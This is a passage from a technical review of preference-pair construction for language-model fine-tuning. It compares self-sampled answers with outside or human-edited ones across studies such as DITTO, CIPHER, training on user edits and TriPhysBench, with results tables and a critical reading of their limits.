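The added pairs set an outside answer against the policy's own, the same construction that did badly in safety training. Here it helped, perhaps because it made up only 10% or 20% of the data. At those shares, authorship can't predict the label for most pairs, so learning to recognise the author reduces the loss only a little. The experiments don't go above 20%, so they can't show at what share the benefit ends. The paper cites earlier work in which training on too much on-policy data was unstable.

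These runs show that quality matters a great deal, but none of them use the policy's own answers as the chosen side. So they can't show how much better an outside answer must be to make up for its text being unfamiliar to the policy.

### Starting models of different strengths

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that the better source depends on the starting model. They compared pairs of UltraFeedback's existing answers, written by other models, with pairs of the policy's own answers. They used the same UltraFeedback prompts for every model and PairRM, a reward model, to label all the pairs. Both sides of the pair changed source together, as in *CROCO*.

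To predict which set of answers would work better, Sun and colleagues measured how often the reward model preferred the policy's answers to the outside ones. They recommend using the policy's own answers if those win more than half the time. (Their results caption defines the score as the outside answers' share of wins, but the numbers fit their rule only if it is the policy's share.) The table shows AlpacaEval win rates after one round of training.

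| Starting model | Policy's share of wins | Before training | After outside pairs | After self-sampled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 40% | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Phi-2 | 23% | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 22% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Zephyr-7B after a round on outside pairs | 66% | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 |

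The strong model gained more from its own answers, and the weaker ones gained more from the outside text. After one round of training on outside pairs, Zephyr began to gain more from its own answers. The rule failed once, when Zephyr won 58% of the comparisons after a first round on its own answers but still gained more from the outside pairs (8.5 points versus 5.5). The results for the three weakest models are less informative, since their win rates were so low that a difference of 1 or 2 points may be chance.

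Sun and colleagues explain the switch with two stages. A weak model needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and a stronger one needs high-quality examples close to what it can already write. They tested this by training Zephyr on pairs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose answers were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama pairs raised Zephyr's win rate to 13.5, no better than training on its own answers and well below the 20.8 from UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on Llama's answers raised the win rate to 29.3, compared with 23.8 for more UltraFeedback and 33.3 for Zephyr's own answers. Neither Llama's answers nor UltraFeedback's came from Zephyr, so being on-policy can't explain the difference between them.

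The starting model also seems to matter in the experiments with agents. When Song and colleagues ran ETO on an untuned model without demonstrations, preference training on the model's own attempts lowered its score.

### Why the results disagree

The studies above differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can only suggest why taking the chosen side from an outside source helped the agents but did harm in safety training. There are four possible causes, some better supported than others.

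The explanation with the most evidence is that the outside text was checked. When Li and colleagues removed CSO's success test, Claude's corrections led to about 45 correct answers on GAIA, barely more than the 44 from self-sampled pairs. So nearly all of the expert's advantage in the source comparison could have come from checking that the policy could use the corrections. The evidence is still thin, because a one-question difference means little and removing the test also changed the number of pairs.

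The single-turn results fit the same explanation, although the check there was of quality, not of whether the policy could use the text. In safety training, the pairs whose chosen side always came from the same source had no check, and pairs picked by a reward model produced much safer models. In the experiment with Gemma and Mistral, the reward model's preferences also worked better than always choosing Gemma. But in both cases, using a reward model makes the labels more accurate and also breaks the link between authorship and label. Wang and colleagues describe a version of the GPT-4o pairs in which the reward model picks the better answer. Results for it would help separate the two effects, but their full table of safety results doesn't include it.

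The experiments on models from Phi-2 to Llama-3 also give direct evidence that the strength of the starting policy matters, but they measured chat quality, so their lesson is harder to apply to agents. Li and colleagues tried letting the SFT policy write five candidates at each turn while Claude picked the best one, without further training. On the easiest GAIA questions, the policy then answered about 22 of 39 correctly, up from 18, while CSO reached 24. The policy could therefore already write many of the better turns, and an outside author seems necessary only for the rest. To test this, Li and colleagues could split their source comparison by how often the policy succeeds from each critical step without help. If the expert's advantage came from steps where the policy almost never succeeds, the policy's weakness at those steps would explain the advantage.

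The choice of measure clearly matters, but the evidence is muddled. In *More is Less*, the same constructions gave very different attack rates and almost identical general scores. However, the safety models trained on SafeRLHF prompts and the general ones on UltraFeedback prompts, so the training data changed along with the test. Style may also affect the measures differently. A judge model that compares chat answers can reward or penalise a writing habit, whereas a GAIA answer is marked only right or wrong, so an agent might pick up Claude's phrasing without scoring lower. Li and colleagues didn't compare the agent's writing before and after training or test its safety, so the training might have caused damage that their benchmarks can't detect.

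The length of the compared text is the least tested explanation. CSO compares a single turn, while the chat and safety experiments compare whole answers, which give the policy more wording to imitate. No study above varied length while keeping the source fixed. A result from mathematics suggests that outside text can still do worse when the compared spans are short. In 2024 Lai and colleagues, who introduced Step-DPO, compared corrections to a single wrong step of a solution. The model's own corrections worked better than those by humans or GPT-4, which they attributed to the unfamiliarity of the outside text. A step in mathematics consists entirely of reasoning, so wording makes up more of the comparison than in a turn that ends in a tool call. CSO's $\beta$ was also five times the value in the safety experiments, which may matter. Testing these explanations would take an agent experiment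 that varies the length of the corrected text and $\beta$ separately, with the same corrections throughout.

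## User studies and training reports on human demonstrations and edits

Stronger models wrote most of the outside text in the experiments so far, but people also supply the chosen side of a pair, either by writing an example of what they want or by fixing a model's draft before using it. Researchers have mostly studied this with single-response writing tasks, such as emails and summaries, where the goal is usually to make the model write the way one person likes. An expert's phrasing is therefore a large part of what an email assistant needs to learn, though learning it would not help a shopping agent.

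### A few demonstrations ranked above the model's own samples

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), which adapts a model to one person using fewer than ten examples of that person's writing. It begins with a short run of SFT on the examples. The tuned model then writes several new responses to each example's prompt. Each response forms a pair with the person's own text, with the model's response as the rejected side. Seven examples with ten responses each give 70 pairs, and the model can generate more at any time.

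DITTO draws new samples as the policy changes and keeps the old ones. It ranks the person's texts first, then the samples from each policy, newest to oldest.

In each training batch, 70% of the pairs set a demonstration against a sample from the newest policy, 20% set a demonstration against an older sample, and 10% set a newer sample against an older one. Nobody has judged the pairs of two samples, so their ranking rests on the assumption that the policy improves each round. Shaikh and colleagues found this to be generally true but can't guarantee it. The reference policy stays fixed at the model after SFT. SPIN, which also prefers human answers to the model's own, replaces its reference every round.

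The main test used 20 authors, ten of emails and blog posts and ten of news articles, with seven training texts each. The base model was Mistral 7B Instruct. GPT-4 compared two generated texts with a real one by the author and picked the closer match. The table gives each method's win rate against all the others, so an average method scores 50%.

| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
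|---|---|---|
| Mistral, prompt only | 27.3 | 18.1 |
| Mistral, examples in the prompt | 46.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4, prompt only | 31.9 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 |
| SPIN | 51.6 | 62.1 |
| SFT | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 |

SPIN did worse than SFT on both sets, although it trained on the same demonstrations. Training a model to prefer a person's text over its own samples therefore doesn't help by itself, at least with so few examples. DITTO's lead must come from other details of its method.

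In an ablation on the emails and blog posts, the full method scored 70.1. Removing the pairs that prefer newer samples over older ones lowered the score by 2 points, and removing the older samples lowered it by 6.5. Sampling all the rejected responses only once, at the start, lowered it to 57.3. Updating the reference policy each round, as SPIN does, lowered it to 45.8.

The last result gives some support to the suspicion that replacing the reference policy each round contributed to ETO's decline, since this ablation changes only the reference update and performance fell sharply. Shaikh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which is plausible when nearly all the chosen responses come from seven texts. A fixed reference only delays the problem, since DITTO also got worse after more than six rounds.

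### Going beyond the demonstrator

Shaikh and colleagues also argue that DITTO can do better than the person it learns from, which SFT can't do because it only imitates. Their argument rests on an identity. Let $J(\pi^*)$ be the best possible value of reward minus the drift penalty, $\hat\pi$ the trained policy, and $D$ the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The trained policy's average reward is then

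$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] = J(\pi^*) - \beta D(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta D(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The policy beats the demonstrator whenever the right-hand side exceeds the demonstrations' average reward. This is true of any policy, however it was trained, and checking it requires the true reward and the best policy, which are both unknown. The experiments can't show whether the policy beats the demonstrator either, because GPT-4 judged resemblance to the author, which made the author's own text the ceiling.

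### The user study

Shaikh and colleagues ran a user study with 16 people recruited from Twitter, many of them PhD students used to prompting language models. Each participant named four email-writing tasks, then wrote two demonstrations each for two of the tasks. They could start from a GPT-4 draft, and they often changed nearly half of it. To test the methods, participants compared emails for each of the other two tasks. They saw one email from each of five methods in every possible pairing, without knowing which method wrote which. This gave 320 judgements, with each method appearing in 128.

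| Method | Win rate | Comparisons won out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompt only | 27.3 | 35 |
| GPT-4, participant's own prompt | 46.9 | 60 |
| GPT-4, demonstrations in the prompt | 51.6 | 66 |
| SFT | 55.5 | 71 |
| DITTO | 68.8 | 88 |

The paper reports that DITTO's lead over every other method is statistically significant. But only 32 judgements, from 16 people, compared DITTO directly with SFT, so the size of that gap is uncertain. SPIN was not in the study. Part of DITTO's appeal may have been that its emails used stock phrases such as "hope this message finds you well" far less often than GPT-4's.

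Participants edited drafts, but the study didn't test those edits as preference pairs. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and Mistral wrote the rejected side of each pair, so no pair compared a participant's edited email with its original draft.

One of the paper's authors also compared demonstrations with ordinary preference labels, writing four demonstrations and labelling 500 pairs of Mistral's outputs. DPO on 500 pairs from the original Mistral brought no improvement relative to DITTO. When a Mistral already tuned on the demonstrations wrote the pairs, matching DITTO still took more than 500 of them. The original model's emails were probably all unlike the author's, so choosing the better of two revealed little about the style the author wanted. This is the clearest case so far where pairs whose chosen response came from outside the model beat self-sampled pairs by a wide margin, but it involves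 one person and 20 test pairs.

Because the training was narrow, DITTO models often refused to write programs, and one replied, "I have no idea how to write code." The training changed only a small set of added weights, and removing these for other kinds of request restored the ability. DITTO also took 15 minutes on seven demonstrations, while SFT took 2 minutes.

### Turning edits into instructions

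A user who edits a model's draft also creates a preference pair, which a developer can use without fine-tuning. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, had a language model read each draft and its edited version and describe what the user seemed to want, such as "bullet points, brief". Their method, CIPHER, stores these descriptions. For a new task, it finds the most similar past tasks, merges their descriptions, and adds the result to the prompt.

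The test used 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user had a different hidden preference for each type of document, such as question-and-answer summaries for film reviews and bullet points for Wikipedia pages. It edited every draft that didn't match its preference. The score is the total number of tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced, so lower is better.

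| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, five similar tasks | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by about a third for summaries and two thirds for emails, but a model that knew the user's true preference needed about a fifth as much editing as CIPHER, so inferring the preference is evidently the hard part. A wrong guess can be worse than none, since a version that inferred a single preference for all documents needed more edits on summaries than a model that did no learning.

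CIPHER had two small human evaluations. In one, seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 73.3% of cases they preferred CIPHER's to those from a model with past edits in its prompt. In the other, three people edited outputs to fit an assigned preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's outputs unchanged, compared with 76.7% when the model was given the preference. Because the editors were applying assigned preferences, the second evaluation doesn't measure how well CIPHER serves people's own preferences.

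This approach avoids text mismatch because the model still writes every word itself and only the description comes from the edit. Gao and colleagues decided against fine-tuning because training a separate model for every user is expensive and can invalidate the safety testing done before release.

### The same edits as targets, preferences or costs

When fine-tuning is affordable, a developer can use an edit in several ways. SFT can train on the edited text as the right answer. DPO can use the edited text as the preferred response and the draft as the rejected one. Reinforcement learning can train the model to reduce the amount of editing. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analysed all three methods and tested SFT and DPO.

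Their analysis starts from an assumption about users. If $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the chance that a user turns draft $y$ into $y'$, they assume

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy with the least expected editing, after the usual penalty for drift. Users may edit in either direction, but they more often move towards text that the best policy would write. The reference policy writes the drafts. So among pairs made up of the same two texts, the log-odds that $y'$ is the edit and $y$ the draft are

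$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the margin of the best policy, so DPO can in principle learn the right thing even though a user wrote one side of every pair. The DPO loss is lowest when $\beta m$ equals the log-odds, so it recovers the best policy exactly only at $\beta = 1$ and overshoots at smaller values. (The paper's version of this step omits a factor of $1/\beta$, which hides the overshoot.)

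The assumption is demanding because it requires a user who sometimes turns paragraphs into bullet points to sometimes do the reverse, unless the best policy never writes paragraphs. If a user corrects a fault every time and never reintroduces it, the same side wins every pair, so there is no finite best margin.

The theory also predicts when each method should do well. SFT copies the edited text, so it also learns the flaws the user left in. If users correct an email's greeting but leave its tone alone, more of their edits won't teach the tone. In the theorem, this leftover error shrinks as a single edit becomes more likely to produce the best possible text. DPO avoids this error because it only needs the edit to be an improvement. But the amount of data that guarantees a good result grows steeply with $V$, a bound on the size of the scaled log-probability ratios. Raising $V$ from 2 to 5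 multiplies that amount by about 250, so the guarantee is less useful when the reference policy would rarely write the chosen text.

### What happened when they trained on edits

Misra and colleagues reused the summary and email tasks from Gao and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts and Qwen3-32B simulated the user. A "strong" user fixed everything that violated its preferences, while a "weak" user fixed a random subset. The training sets had 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails for each type of user. All tests used the strong user. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, over three runs, and lower is better.

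| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT on the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO, edit over draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and SFT losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As predicted, SFT did much better on summaries with complete edits than with partial ones. DPO alone was the best of the four methods on emails, or tied for best, but on summaries from the strong user it made the model worse than it was before training. Adding the SFT loss in that case cut the editing to about a fifth. Agentic-DPO's preference stage also helped only with an SFT anchor.

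In these pairs, the rejected side is the model's own draft and the chosen side is a corrected version of it, a form the displacement experiments lacked. Misra and colleagues found that models trained with DPO, alone or combined with SFT, tended to repeat text until they ran out of tokens, so the researchers cut off any output once it had repeated 200 characters. This looks like a training failure, and likelihood displacement could have caused it, but the paper doesn't report the log-probabilities that would show whether it did.

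In the experiment, DPO did harm on the summaries, which needed nearly as many changes as they had words and so were effectively rewritten. It worked on the emails, which needed about half as many changes. These results don't support the idea that small edits are the harmful ones, but with only two tasks, the difference could easily have another cause, such as the length of the texts.

A developer can also keep all the trained models and choose between them based on user edits. Misra and colleagues did this with a bandit algorithm, which tries each model and increasingly uses the one whose drafts need the fewest changes. Across the four settings, its worst shortfall from the best method was 0.159, practically tied with 0.161 for the combined loss. The bandit beat the combined loss only on emails with weak-user training. The methods ranked in much the same order when Llama-3.3-70B played the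 test user.

Misra and colleagues left the cost-based method untested because it was hard to implement, so its value is unknown. They chose training settings by the likelihood the model assigned to held-out edits, which isn't the same as how much editing its drafts would need and may favour some methods over others. All the users were simulated and followed written lists of preferences, and real users are less consistent.

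### A fallback for tasks the policy never solves

When agent developers build pairs from the policy's own attempts, some tasks yield no success to put on the chosen side. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe one way around this in *TriPhysBench*. They made the TriPhys models by training three Qwen models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, to use web search and a Python interpreter to answer physics questions about videos.

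After SFT, each model attempts the 300 training questions again. A successful attempt must give an answer close to the correct one, use the right value from its search, and reach a minimum score for its reasoning. The best successful attempt becomes the chosen side, and an attempt with a wrong or missing answer becomes the rejected side. If no attempt succeeds, the chosen side is the best verified trajectory for that question from the earlier SFT data.

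Models, not people, wrote all of those trajectories. For most sources, the untuned model solved the question itself, and Gemini-3.6-Flash then rewrote the final answer as a series of steps. Some trajectories come from a partly trained model that continued an attempt stuck in endless searching. For questions the untuned model never got right, Gemini wrote the whole solution.

The fallback therefore brings in another model's text where the policy is weakest, since a question with no successes after SFT is likely one the policy never solved before. The mismatch should be smaller than with a fresh expert solution because, as in ETO, the policy has already trained on these trajectories. Unlike ETO, the method uses outside text only where the policy has no success of its own, according to the main text. However, the appendix lists the chosen side as the best trajectory from the SFT data, so it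 is unclear how many pairs, if any, used the policy's new successes.

The DPO loss has no SFT anchor. It divides each side's log-probability change by that side's length in tokens, then multiplies the difference by 265, which is $\beta = 0.1$ times the average number of tokens per trajectory. If the chosen side's tokens gain only 2% more in probability than the rejected side's, the scaled margin is about 5.3 and the gradient weight is 0.005. Training lasted only 18 steps on roughly 140 pairs. The table shows answer scores out of 100 on 110 test questions.

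| Model | Untuned | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriPhys-4B | 46.4 | 51.0 | 54.2 |
| TriPhys-9B | 46.9 | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| TriPhys-27B | 49.4 | 49.4 | 58.2 |

DPO added between 1.2 and 8.7 points. The standard error of each score is about 4.8 points, and each model was trained only once, so only the largest model's gain is hard to attribute to chance. Even that gain reflects the whole preference stage, because Sun and colleagues didn't train a version without the fallback. They also don't report how many pairs used it. Leaving out the questions with no successful attempt would be an easy way to test whether the older trajectories help or whether the gain comes entirely from the policy's own successes.
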